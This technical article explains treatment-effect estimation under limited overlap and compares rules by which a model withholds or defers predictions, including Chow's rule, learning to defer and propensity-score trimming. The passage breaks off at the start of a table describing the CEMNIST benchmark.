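# When a model should decline to predict a treatment effect, and how rejection methods compare

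## Individual treatment effects, overlap and covariate shift

A treatment-effect model estimates how much a treatment would change a particular person's outcome, given that person's recorded details. Researchers train such models on past cases and use the estimates to suggest who should receive a drug, a job-training place or a course. The model produces an estimate for anyone whose details a user enters, even if no past case is comparable. Some research therefore studies rejection rules, under which the model withholds its estimate for certain people and, where someone still has to decide, defers the case to a human expert. These rules use a few ideas from causal inference, the branch of statistics for learning the effects of actions from data.

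### Two potential outcomes, one observation

A doctor is considering prescribing a drug to a woman with high blood pressure. Y is the fall in her systolic pressure over three months, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), so a larger Y is better. Her two potential outcomes are Y(1), the fall if she takes the drug, and Y(0), the fall if she does not. If Y(1) is 12 and Y(0) is 4, the drug lowers her pressure by an extra 8 mmHg. This difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is her individual treatment effect (ITE).

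No one can measure a drug's effect on an individual patient, because she either takes the drug or goes without it, and the other outcome never happens. Giving her the drug next year instead wouldn't solve this, because she would be older and in different health. A larger dataset doesn't help either. Suppose that half of the treated patients improve, and so do half of the untreated patients. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in everyone who would have recovered without it. The records would be the same in both cases. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, state that without strong additional assumptions, the observable data are compatible with more than one set of individual effects.

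Models estimate an average instead. Write x for the patient's covariates, the measured characteristics that the model takes as input: age, weight, kidney function and so on. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the mean ITE among people who share x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

People with the same CATE can have very different individual effects. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, constructed a case in which each person's effect is 1 + x + z, where x is recorded and z is not. The two are negatively correlated in such a way that the CATE equals 1 for everyone. But the individual effects vary so much that, by his equations, about 36% of people do worse with the treatment than without it.

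The CATE is still the best guess at a person's ITE. Künzel and colleagues split the expected squared error of any ITE estimate into the spread of individual effects around τ(x), which no estimator can change, and the squared distance between the estimate and τ(x). An estimator that minimises its squared distance from the CATE therefore also minimises the error for the individual. Many machine-learning papers write "ITE" when they mean the CATE. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) stopped doing so in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* because the recorded features may not fully determine a person's own effect.

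### What the data must satisfy

Records from ordinary practice give each past patient's covariates x, treatment t (1 for the drug, 0 for none) and outcome under that treatment. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, give three assumptions under which such records determine the CATE. Like nearly all of this literature, they also take for granted that one patient's treatment does not affect other patients' outcomes and that "the drug" is the same treatment for everyone.

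One assumption is no hidden confounding, which means that the covariates include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors tended to give the drug to patients who looked robust but did not record robustness, the treated patients would have done better even without the drug, and the estimated effect would include that advantage. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether this happened. When Vegetabile let the unrecorded z influence who received treatment, the mean squared error of the CATE estimates rose from about 0.02 to 5.7, even though he had fitted the correct form of equation.

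Overlap requires that people with covariates x had some chance of receiving the drug and some chance of not receiving it. The propensity score, e(x) = P(t = 1 | x), is the probability of treatment, so overlap means 0 < e(x) < 1 for every x of interest. Many analyses need the stricter condition η < e(x) < 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Johansson and colleagues give an example where overlap fails, a study in which everyone over 30 received the treatment and no one under 30 did. If age affects the outcome, the data may not be enough to determine the effect at any age. Good medical practice also produces such gaps. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) observe that where clear guidelines exist, doctors nearly always treat certain patients the same way, so no evidence accumulates on the alternative.

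These two requirements are hard to meet together. Each added covariate makes hidden confounding less plausible, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, which pushes propensity scores towards 0 and 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that, as the number of covariates grows, strict overlap forces the average gap between the covariate means of treated and untreated people towards zero. Overlap is therefore likely to be poor for some patients when a model uses their whole medical records.

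The remaining assumption is that past and future patients come from the same population. When all three hold,

τ(x) = E[Y | x, t = 1] − E[Y | x, t = 0],

and both terms on the right are averages of outcomes that somebody actually recorded.

### Fit two models and subtract

The simplest estimator applies this formula directly. Suppose the clinic holds records of 1,000 patients, 400 of whom took the drug. The analyst fits one regression, m₁(x), to the 400 treated patients and another, m₀(x), to the 600 untreated ones. For a new patient, the estimated effect is m₁(x) − m₀(x). Künzel and colleagues call this the T-learner, T for "two", and any regression method can be used for the two models. In their S-learner ("single"), the analyst fits one model with the treatment as an ordinary input, then runs it twice, with t = 1 and with t = 0. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests*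 (2026) notes that this single model can fail to use the treatment among the other inputs.

A fitted regression is a formula, so it returns a number for any x. A linear model multiplies age by a coefficient whether the patient is 60 or 110. A decision tree sends every input to one of its leaves, and a neural network can pass any vector of the right length through its weights. Jesson and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that, because standard training produces a single set of parameters, the user gets a single prediction with no indication of whether x lies inside the training data.

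Estimates of individual treatment effects can be wrong even where data are available. Künzel and colleagues describe a study with ten treated people, many untreated people and a true effect of exactly 1 for everyone. An analyst reasonably fits a straight line to the small treated group and a more complex curve, with jumps, to the large untreated group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two fits, so it also has jumps and appears to vary from person to person, even though the true effect is constant.

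### Lack of overlap as a covariate shift

In machine learning, covariate shift means that the distribution of covariates differs between training and use, while the distribution of outcomes given covariates stays the same. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) defines it formally, with training cases drawn from P(X) × P(Y|X) and the cases on which the model is used drawn from Q(X) × P(Y|X). A model trained at one hospital and used at another with older patients is under covariate shift if patients of the same age and condition respond alike in both places.

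The two-model estimator faces a covariate shift even if it is used only in the original clinic, because the analyst trains m₁ only on treated patients but applies it to everyone. Let x now be the profile of patients with advanced kidney disease, for whom the clinic's doctors avoid the drug.

| | All patients | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| With profile x | 50 | 1 | 49 |
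| Share with profile x | 5% | 0.25% | 8.2% |

One patient in fifty with this profile took the drug, so e(x) = 0.02. Bayes' rule gives the profile's share among the treated:

p(x | t = 1) = e(x) p(x) / p(t = 1) = 0.02 × 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.0025

The profile is twenty times rarer in the training data of m₁ than among the patients the doctor will use the model on. This factor is p(t = 1)/e(x), which grows without limit as e(x) approaches zero. For m₀ the corresponding factor is 0.6/0.98, about 0.6, so kidney patients are overrepresented in the untreated group. If the doctors had given nearly every kidney patient the drug, m₀ would have been short of data instead.

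Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, concluded that if a lack of overlap is a covariate shift for one arm's model, then tools that detect unfamiliar inputs in ordinary prediction can also detect a lack of overlap. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, built prediction intervals on the same structure. In their set-up, the outcome law is unchanged because there is no hidden confounding, which guarantees that treated patients with profile x respond to the drug like all patients with profile x. If the one treated kidney patient received the drug because she looked unusually strong, the outcome law differs too, and the problem is no longer only a covariate shift.

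### Three ways of being short of data

A new patient may be unlike anyone in the records, such as a man of 25 at a clinic that has only treated people over 60. Here p(x) is close to zero, and m₁ and m₀ both extrapolate. For the kidney patients, the records include 49 cases for fitting m₀ but only one for m₁. Even if m₀ accurately predicts what happens without the drug, the estimated effect can still be wrong, because it is the difference between the two predictions and includes any error in m₁.

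Other patients have similar cases in both arms, but only a few. Suppose four people in the records have a certain blood disorder, and two of them were treated. Their propensity score is 0.5, so overlap is as good as it can be, but the estimated effect for them depends on only four outcomes.

The propensity score is a poor measure of this shortage. If outcomes among patients with the same profile have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg in each arm, and the analyst uses only patients with that profile, the standard error of the estimated effect is 10.1 mmHg for the kidney patients and 10.0 mmHg for those with the blood disorder. These standard errors are almost the same, although the propensity scores are 0.02 and 0.5. If the clinic had a million records in the same proportions, the kidney patients' propensity score would still be 0.02, but 1,000 of them would have taken the drug and the standard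 error would fall to about 0.3 mmHg. A regression that also used patients with similar profiles would give other figures, but it would have to assume that the similarity holds.

The standard error in this example reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. More data on treated kidney patients would remove it for that group, but another thousand untreated kidney patients would barely change the estimate. The 10 mmHg scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the outcome itself, and remains however many records the clinic collects. Even someone who knew the CATE exactly would be unsure how this woman's blood pressure will respond. Since the CATE is an average, rejection rules for it mostly concern epistemic uncertainty, which Bayesian models measure as the variance of the estimate across many models that fit the data.

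Hidden confounding is a third kind of uncertainty, which Gutman and colleagues call causal uncertainty. They stress that it does not shrink as the sample grows. A million records that all lack the same confounder yield a precise but wrong estimate, so analysts handle hidden confounding separately, by bounding how far off the estimate could be.

### Measuring the error

Two measures recur in tests of these models. The first is root PEHE, from "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects". *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) defines PEHE as the squared error of the estimated CATE, averaged over the distribution of covariates:

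PEHE = ∫ (τ̂(x) − τ(x))² p(x) dx

Its square root is in the units of the outcome, here mmHg. The second measure, the recommendation error rate, is the share of recommendations that favour the worse option, regardless of the size of the error. The model recommends the drug if the estimated effect is positive and advises against it if the estimated effect is negative.

If three patients have true effects of 8, 2 and −3 mmHg and a model estimates 6, 3 and 1, the errors are −2, 1 and 4, and root PEHE is √7, about 2.6. One recommendation in three is wrong, since the last patient would receive a drug that harms her. If the model rejects her, root PEHE over the remaining two falls to about 1.6 and the error rate falls to zero. The two measures can also rank errors differently. An estimate of 30 for a true effect of 8 greatly increases root PEHE but leaves the recommendation correct, while an estimate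 of 0.5 for a true effect of −0.5 adds little to root PEHE but makes the recommendation wrong.

In their 2020 tests, Jesson and colleagues assigned a loss of 1 to each wrong recommendation and 0 to each withheld one. A model that rejects everybody therefore gets a perfect score, so comparing rejection rules makes sense only at the same rejection rate, the share of people for whom the model declines to answer.

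Computing either measure requires the true effect, which real data never contain. Testers therefore use semi-synthetic data, keeping the covariates of real people but simulating the outcomes from a chosen formula, so that they know τ(x) for everyone. The most widely used example takes its covariates from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised trial of support for premature infants with low birth weight. The dataset's designer removed the treated children of non-white mothers, which made the treated and untreated groups differ, as they would in ordinary practice. This left 747 children, 139 treated and 608 untreated, with 25 covariates. The datasets of the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Competition (ACIC 2016) use 4,802 real observations with 58 covariates, and the organisers simulated the treatments as well as the outcomes.

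Whoever writes the outcome formula determines, often unintentionally, which methods will do well. In *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, Curth and van der Schaar (2021) examined why neural networks beat causal forests, a method built from decision trees, so clearly on IHDP. In that dataset, the untreated outcome is an exponential function of the covariates and the treated outcome is a linear one. This makes the effect hard to estimate directly, as causal forests do. When they kept the same children and covariates but changed the formula to make the effect simple and additive, the causal forest performed best throughout. They also found that the spread of true effects ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across the dataset's 100 simulated versions, so an average error over all versions mostly reflects a few extreme ones.

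## Why a model should sometimes decline to predict an effect

A model should decline to predict for some patients if four claims hold. The model's errors fall mainly on certain patients. The clinic can identify those patients before treatment by computing a score. A wrong prediction is worse than no prediction. And the fallback, which may be an expert, a safe default or a delay to gather more data, is better for those patients than the model's prediction. Even if the first three claims are true, a clinic could do harm by sending patients to a doctor whose judgement is worse than the model's estimate.

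### Finding the patients with large errors

Suppose a model makes 100 wrong recommendations among 1,000 patients. If the errors are spread randomly across patients, rejecting 200 patients leaves about 80 errors among the other 800, so the error rate stays at about 10%. If instead 50 of the errors are among 200 patients and the model rejects those 200, the error rate among the other 800 drops to 6.25%.

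A treatment-effect model's errors can be uneven because the records hold few cases of one treatment for some kinds of patient. *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data* (Sundin, Schulam and colleagues, 2019) studies Type S errors, in which a model gets the sign of an effect wrong and so favours the worse treatment. The paper derives a lower bound on the probability of such an error and shows that the bound rises with the local imbalance between treated and untreated patients. The bound guarantees some errors where the imbalance is high, but it doesn't determine how many. In simulations with 200 outcome formulas and six training sets for each, imbalance correlated moderately with the actual rate of sign errors.

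The model also estimated its own rate of sign errors, and this estimate correlated at about 0.7 with the actual rate. This is good evidence for a usable score, but it is indirect because each point in the correlation is a whole dataset. Rejection depends on ranking patients within a dataset, and a score could do that badly even if it separates easy datasets from hard ones.

A clinic can't check the ranking on its own patients either, because it doesn't observe their true treatment effects. In ordinary prediction, an analyst can set aside some labelled cases and check which ones the model got wrong. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, explain that a threshold can be chosen to meet either a minimum share of inputs that the model must answer or a maximum error among its answers. The clinic can meet a target share using only the scores of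 held-out patients, but it would need their true effects to verify a maximum error directly.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow gave the standard rule for weighing a wrong answer against no answer in 1970. Let ℓ be the loss from an answer and a the cost of rejecting. Let g(x) be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it rejects. The expected cost, in the form that Ruggieri and Pugnana give, is

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) g(X) + a(1 − g(X))]

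where f(X) is the model's answer and Y is the truth. Each patient adds either the expected loss or a, so the total is smallest if the model rejects x whenever

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x] > a.

If a wrong recommendation carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of 0.2, the model should reject every patient whose recommendation has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. When the probabilities are known, the likelier of two options is wrong at most half the time, so the rule never rejects if the rejection penalty is 0.5 or more. If the rejection penalty is zero, the rule rejects every patient whose recommendation has any chance of being wrong. The 2020 tests by Jesson and colleagues correspond to this last case because they applied no penalty for withholding a recommendation. Some work on treatment policies expresses the same trade-off as a bonus for abstaining.

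Whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer therefore depends on the setting. A patient with mildly raised blood pressure can wait a week for a specialist, so a is small. In an emergency, waiting may do more harm than either drug, and the model should give a prediction even if it is little better than a guess.

Chow's proof that his rule is optimal assumes the true probabilities are known, but a model only has estimates of them. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that thresholds on a model's confidence are generally suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible classifier. This is a serious problem for treatment effects, because a model that has extrapolated badly to kidney patients may also badly misestimate its error for them, so the rule may accept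 the predictions it most needs to reject.

### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two types of rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the model declines because the correct answer is unclear, for example because patients with the same test results can have different diseases. In novelty rejection, it declines because the input is unlike the training data. In both types, a stricter threshold for answering usually lowers the error rate on the cases the model answers but raises the rejection rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual plot of this trade-off, the error-reject curve.

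Ambiguity means something different for treatment effects than for diagnoses. A treatment recommendation is ambiguous when the patient's CATE is close to zero, because a small error in the estimate then reverses it. The choice also matters least for these patients. Noise in the outcome does not make a recommendation ambiguous by itself. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg on average among people like this patient, recommending it is sensible even if individual responses vary by 10 mmHg. When the effect is close to zero, more data help only slowly. With a scatter of 10 mmHg in each arm, the clinic would need about 3,200 similar patients per arm for an effect of 0.5 mmHg to be two standard errors from zero.

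Novelty also has to be defined differently for treatment effects. A typical novelty detector estimates how common each input is in the training data and rejects the rare ones. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a healthcare example in which the detector withheld predictions for patients younger than those in the training set. But the kidney patients in the earlier example make up 5% of the clinic's records and are scarce only among the treated patients, so a detector trained on all the records might well accept them.

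One detector for ordinary classification, which Ruggieri and Pugnana also describe, measures how common x is within each class and keeps the highest value, so an input counts as familiar if it resembles members of at least one class. Predicting a treatment effect requires similar people in both arms, so the natural analogue keeps the lowest value. For the kidney patients, the highest value is 8.2% and the lowest is 0.25%.

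### Declining to estimate and declining to recommend

A clinic may want a model to state how much a drug would help, or only whether to prescribe it. Chow's rule rejects different patients in the two cases because the losses differ. If the loss is the squared error of the estimated effect, the expected loss is the variance of the effect given the data, assuming that the model's uncertainty is correct. If the loss is 1 for favouring the worse treatment, the expected loss is the chance that the estimate has the wrong sign. Under a normal approximation, Sundin and colleagues give this chance as

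Φ(−|mean| / standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Patient A has an estimated effect of 10 mmHg with a standard deviation of 3, and patient B has an estimated effect of 0.5 mmHg with a standard deviation of 1. A variance rule rejects A first. But the chance that the estimate has the wrong sign is about 0.0004 for A and 0.31 for B, so a clinic that only wants to know whether to prescribe the drug should reject B first. The clinic could withhold the 10 mmHg estimate from A's doctor and still recommend the drug with confidence.

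Counting every wrong sign as equally bad ignores how much a patient loses by taking the worse option, which is very little for B. The last row of the table gives the expected loss in mmHg from following the recommendation, compared with always choosing the better treatment. The table also includes a patient C, whose estimated effect is 3 mmHg with a standard deviation of 4.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
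|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect (mmHg) | 10 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation (mmHg) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of the wrong sign | 0.0004 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Expected loss (mmHg) | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The three measures rank the patients in different orders. The model would reject C first, then A, then B by variance; B, C, A by the chance of a wrong sign; and C, B, A by expected loss. If an expert has time to review only one patient, C has the most to gain. B's expected loss of 0.2 mmHg is too small for a blood-pressure cuff to detect.

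Whether the model should decline also depends on the decision threshold. If the drug's side effects are worth bearing only for a fall of more than 8 mmHg, the chance that the drug is the wrong choice for A rises from 0.0004 to about 0.25. Gutman and colleagues defer to the doctor whenever the range of plausible effects includes both positive and negative values. If that range extends two standard deviations either side of the estimate, A's range is 4 to 16 mmHg, so the model recommends the drug for A, while B and C go to the doctor. With a threshold of 8 mmHg instead of zero, A would also go to the doctor.

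Sundin and colleagues add the outcome noise in both arms, which makes the standard deviation in their version of the formula larger. With noise of 10 mmHg per arm, A's figure becomes 0.24 and B's 0.49. These figures estimate the chance that the individual patient would do better without the drug, assuming that the noise in the two potential outcomes is independent, which no data can confirm. A doctor choosing between treatments for people like A should still prescribe the drug, because the average effect is almost certainly positive. A rule based on the larger figures would reject many patients for whom nobody could make a better treatment choice.

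### The expert may have no better answer

Rejection helps only if the fallback does better than the model, and patients who are hard for the model may be hard for clinicians too. Gutman and colleagues built their system for decisions in which clinicians are very uncertain. Their example is a patient in hospital with acute heart failure who develops a kidney injury. The doctor has to choose a dose of diuretics, but relieving the congestion conflicts with keeping blood flowing to the organs. If the model defers on this patient, the decision goes back to a doctor who was already uncertain about it.

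Research on learning to defer includes the expert's error in the rule. Mao treats ordinary abstention as the special case of a single expert with a constant cost, whereas in general the cost depends on the patient. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, by Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), defines each expert's cost as the loss from that expert's answer plus a consultation fee, and the best policy picks the expert with the lowest expected cost for x. For numerical predictions, *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) compares the model's squared error with the expert's squared error plus a fee.

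Suppose that the model's expected squared error for a patient is 40, the doctor's is 35, and consulting the doctor adds a penalty of 10. The model should answer, since 40 is less than 45, even though the doctor is more accurate. Chow's rule with a constant rejection penalty of 30 would have sent the patient to the doctor, because 40 exceeds 30. Now suppose that a laboratory test would cut the doctor's error to 20 and add a penalty of 5. The total for deferring with the test is then 35, so the model should defer. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the best policy compares experts in this way, each with the most useful extra information. They tested their method only on prediction tasks that did not involve treatment effects.

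Learning to defer is hard to apply to treatment effects because it normally requires training cases with known correct answers, on which the analyst can score both the model and the expert, and no record contains the correct effect. The records do contain the results of the doctors' own choices. The clinic has 50 kidney patients, 49 of them untreated. If outcomes vary by 10 mmHg, the average result of current practice for this group has a standard error of about 1.4 mmHg. The estimated result of giving them all the drug depends on one patient and has a standard error of 10 mmHg. So where overlap is poor, the clinic can measure the results of current practice much more precisely than it can estimate the results of a new policy. If the current results are acceptable, deferring is a cautious choice, though nobody can tell from the records whether the drug would have been better.

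How much a doctor can add to the model's prediction also depends on why data are scarce. Doctors may avoid a drug in kidney patients because trials or pharmacology showed that it harms them, which the model doesn't know. They may also notice something about a patient that nobody recorded. For a blood disorder with four past cases, the doctor may have no more to go on than the model, and deferral then only replaces the model's guess with the doctor's. More data would help such a patient more than deferral would. Sundin and colleagues tested the use of extra data on the IHDP dataset by asking a simulated, error-prone oracle what would have happened to past patients under the other treatment. They chose the questions they expected to reduce sign errors most, and a single answer produced a statistically significant improvement in the share of correct decisions. Real clinicians would have to guess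 at those outcomes, possibly less accurately than the oracle.

Expert time is limited as well. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model whose difficult cases join a queue for human review. The system learns how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence, but it gets feedback only on the cases it defers, and after a delay. Feedback is similarly limited in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, where the errors of experts who weren't consulted generally remain unknown. In a clinic with a full queue, each deferred case delays the review of others, so a test that doesn't penalize deferral overstates its value.

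### Improving the estimator instead

If estimates are poor where overlap is low, researchers could try to improve them there. Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation*, do this for estimators that work in two stages. In the first stage, the analyst estimates outcomes and propensity scores and combines them into a noisy stand-in for each past patient's effect. In the second, the analyst fits a model of the effect to these stand-ins. Regularization keeps that second model simple so that it doesn't fit the noise, and analysts usually apply the same amount everywhere. Melnychuk and colleagues apply more where overlap is low. Their preferred formula sets the amount in proportion to

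λ(x) = 1 / (4e(x)(1 − e(x))) − 1

The regularization strength λ is zero for a propensity score of 0.5, about 0.56 for 0.2 and about 11.8 for the kidney patients' 0.02. In one version, the training procedure randomly blanks out covariates with probability λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.92 for the kidney patients. That is before a rescaling that keeps the average amount of regularization the same as in the ordinary method. Because most of these patients' covariates are blanked out, the second model can fit little more than a constant for them. As the regularization increases, the estimate approaches the average effect in the whole population.

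The gains over uniform regularization depend on the version and the data. In ACIC 2016, each version brought a significant improvement on between 8% and 77% of the 77 datasets. On a harder benchmark that uses images of handwritten digits as covariates, the method reduced the root PEHE of a standard two-stage estimator from 0.711 to 0.684 at the strongest noise setting. An oracle reference scored 0.513, so most of the gap between the standard estimator and the oracle remained.

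The method assumes that effects vary little where overlap is low. Melnychuk and colleagues state this assumption and argue that a simpler model is preferable where data are missing. They also observe that overlap is often low because doctors already know the best treatment, which conflicts with that argument. Suppose that, compared with no treatment, a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg on average but raises it by 5 mmHg in kidney patients, so doctors avoid giving it to them. Regularization moves the estimate for kidney patients from a noisy guess towards the average benefit of 8 mmHg, and the model recommends the drug to them.

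Stronger regularization also makes models fitted to different samples agree more closely. A rejection rule that measures disagreement between fitted models may then accept the kidney patients, because a bias towards the average that all the models share doesn't make them disagree. Better estimators reduce the number of patients worth rejecting, but a clinic that uses one still needs an overlap check that doesn't depend on the regularized estimates.

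### Which patients get rejected

Groups with few records will tend to have higher rejection rates, even if the treatment works equally well for them. Suppose that a clinic has 1,000 records from one ethnic group and 50 from another, with half of each group treated. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.6 mmHg in the larger group and 2.8 mmHg in the smaller. A rule that rejects anyone with a standard error above 2 mmHg would then reject everyone in the smaller group and no one in the larger.

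The IHDP data are an extreme case of this because they contain no treated children of non-white mothers. If the covariates revealed the mother's ethnicity, a rule based on overlap would reject every child of a non-white mother. The average error among the accepted children could still look excellent.

The size of such gaps appears to be mostly unmeasured for treatment-effect models. Research on classifiers with a reject option has studied the problem, and Mao lists a 2021 "disparity-free" approach by Schreuder and Chzhen. Forcing equal rejection rates would make the model predict effects for people about whom it has little data, so groups with equal access to predictions could still get unequal accuracy. Whether a higher rejection rate hurts a group depends on what its members get instead. A prompt appointment with a specialist may be better than the model's recommendation, while a long wait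 or no treatment may be worse. Testers can tell whether a group is harmed only if they report rejection rates, errors and results after deferral separately for each group.

A clinic can sometimes leave fewer patients without a recommendation if it needs to know only the sign of the effect, not its size. If the drug's estimated effect in the smaller group is 8 mmHg, with a standard error of 2.8 mmHg, the chance that the sign is wrong is about 0.002. The variance rule rejects all 50 of these patients, but with a rule based on the sign, the clinic would recommend the drug to all of them.

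## Rejecting by propensity score

One overlap check doesn't require an estimate of the treatment effect. The analyst estimates the propensity score e(x), and the model withholds its recommendation if the score is close to 0 or 1. The cut-offs come from trimming, an older practice in which researchers estimating an average effect drop people with extreme scores from the study.

### Trimming for average effects

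A few patients with extreme scores can make an estimate of the average effect very imprecise. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out which patients to drop to make the estimate as precise as possible. The journal *Biometrika* published a shorter version in 2009.

Suppose that outcomes have the same variance σ² for all patients in both arms. In a large sample of N patients, the variance of a good estimate of the average effect is about

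(σ²/N) × mean of k(x), where k(x) = 1 / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))

The value of k is 4 for a propensity score of 0.5, about 11 for 0.1 and 51 for the kidney patients' score of 0.02. If the analyst keeps only a share q of the patients, the variance becomes σ²/N times the mean k among those patients, divided by q. Dropping patients with a high k lowers the mean, but it also reduces q.

In the clinic's 1,000 records, 50 kidney patients have a score of 0.02. If the other 950, of whom 399 took the drug, all have a score of 0.42 and so a k of 4.1, the mean k over everyone is 6.5. Without the kidney patients, the mean is 4.1, or 4.3 after dividing by 0.95 to adjust for the smaller sample. Dropping 5% of the patients therefore cuts the variance of the estimated average effect by a third. With outcome noise of 10 mmHg, the standard error falls from 0.80 to 0.66 mmHg.

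The best cut-off minimises the variance, which can be written as (σ²/N) × S/q², where S is the sum of k over the patients kept, divided by N. Dropping a further small share δ of patients, each with the value k, lowers S by δk and q² by about 2δq. This reduces the variance if k is greater than 2S/q, which is twice the mean k among the patients kept. The variance is therefore lowest when the analyst drops every patient whose k exceeds twice that mean, or keeps everyone if no patient's k does. Because k depends only on the propensity score and is symmetric around a score of 0.5, this rule keeps patients with scores between some α and 1 − α.

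Crump and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb of keeping only cases with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Over the range of score distributions they tried, the variance under this rule was never more than 4% above the optimum, while a cut-off of 0.01 could do considerably worse. They applied the optimal rule to a comparison of 185 people on a job-training programme with 2,490 people from a survey, who had earned about twelve times as much in the year before. The best cut-off was 0.066, which left 312 of the 2,675 people and, by their calculation, reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000.

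Other cut-offs come from comparing the scores in the two arms. *Some Practical Guidance for the Implementation of Propensity Score Matching* (Caliendo and Kopeinig, 2008) describes two ways. The simpler one keeps only the range of scores that occurs in both arms. If scores run from 0.07 to 0.94 among treated people and from 0.04 to 0.89 among untreated people, the analyst keeps 0.07 to 0.89. This method fails if one arm has a gap inside the range. When both arms run from 0.01 to 0.99 but no untreated person has a score between 0.4 and 0.7, the analyst drops nobody, although treated people in the gap have no one to compare with. The second method estimates how common each score is in each arm and drops people whose score is too rare in either, so it would drop the treated people in the gap. Caliendo and Kopeinig advise plotting the scores before choosing.

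### From an average to a patient

In a study of average effects, trimming changes what is being estimated, because the average then describes only the people who remain. Crump and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the trimmed estimate alongside the one for the full sample. Gutman and colleagues point out that individual recommendations don't have this problem, since each estimate already concerns one kind of patient. However, Jesson and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that a trimmed patient receives no recommendation.

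The argument for the cut-off doesn't apply to individual recommendations either. Crump's rule drops the kidney patients because a noisy estimate for them would make the average over all patients less precise. But that noise doesn't worsen the recommendations for other patients, so the estimate only has to be good enough for the kidney patients themselves.

The optimal cut-off can't show whether a patient's estimate is precise enough to use, because it doesn't depend on the number of records, N. Changing N scales the variance by the same factor whichever patients the analyst keeps. With a million records, the estimate for the kidney patients would be precise, but the rule would still drop them. The cut-off does depend on the other patients' propensity scores. In a small clinic where everyone had a score of 0.05, nobody's k would exceed twice the mean, so the rule would keep them all, however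 poor their estimates.

To test a rejection rule, researchers need a version of it that can reject any chosen share of patients. Jesson and colleagues used one they call propensity quantiles. It sets a lower and an upper threshold on the estimated scores so that the desired share of the training data lies between them, then rejects any new patient whose score falls outside them. They also ran a trimming rule based on Caliendo and Kopeinig's guidelines. For both rules, they estimated the propensity score with a neural network tuned for calibration, so that about 20% of people with a score of 0.2 would have received the treatment.

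When the thresholds are quantiles of the propensity score, the rejection rate determines them, whether or not the patients outside them have poor overlap. If a hospital sets a 30% rejection rate on a dataset where every score lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the rule rejects the patients with scores closest to 0.4 and 0.6, even though overlap is good for all of them.

### Group size and unfamiliar patients

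Crump and colleagues begin with an example of two groups, men and women, which also gives the variance of the estimated effect within one group. If a share p(x) of the N patients has profile x, the variance is

σ² / (N p(x)) × 1 / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))

The propensity score determines only the second factor, which is why the kidney patients and the blood disorder patients had nearly the same standard error. Crump's rule doesn't depend on group size because a small group has little weight in an average. But for a patient in the small group, group size matters as much as overlap.

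When outcome noise varies, k(x) becomes σ₁²(x)/e(x) + σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x)), where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the treated and untreated outcomes. Crump and colleagues give this general version but recommend the simpler one. They argue that analysts can't estimate the noise well where data are scarce, and that it rarely differs by an order of magnitude between patients, whereas group sizes often differ by far more.

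The score can also look excellent for a patient unlike anyone in the records, because a propensity model extrapolates like any fitted regression. Suppose a clinic has only treated people over 60, and a logistic regression gives the log-odds of receiving the drug as −0.02 × (age − 25). The estimated score is 0.33 at age 60 and 0.21 at age 90. For a man of 25 it is 0.5, so the propensity rule would reject him last, although the clinic has no patient within 35 years of his age.

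Counting similar patients in each arm fixes this problem only when patients fall into a few broad profiles. When x is a whole medical record, every patient is unique, so there are no matching patients to count. This is one reason to use the model's epistemic uncertainty as the rejection score instead.

### The CEMNIST test

Jesson and colleagues built a dataset called CEMNIST ("causal effect MNIST") to show how a propensity rule can reject the wrong cases. It is named after MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each image stands for a patient, and the digit determines the chance of treatment and both potential outcomes. For odd digits, the outcome is 1 without treatment and 0 with it; for even digits, the reverse is true. The model receives only the image, the treatment and the outcome under that treatment.

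| Digit | Training images | Treated | Propensity score | True effect | Variance factor |
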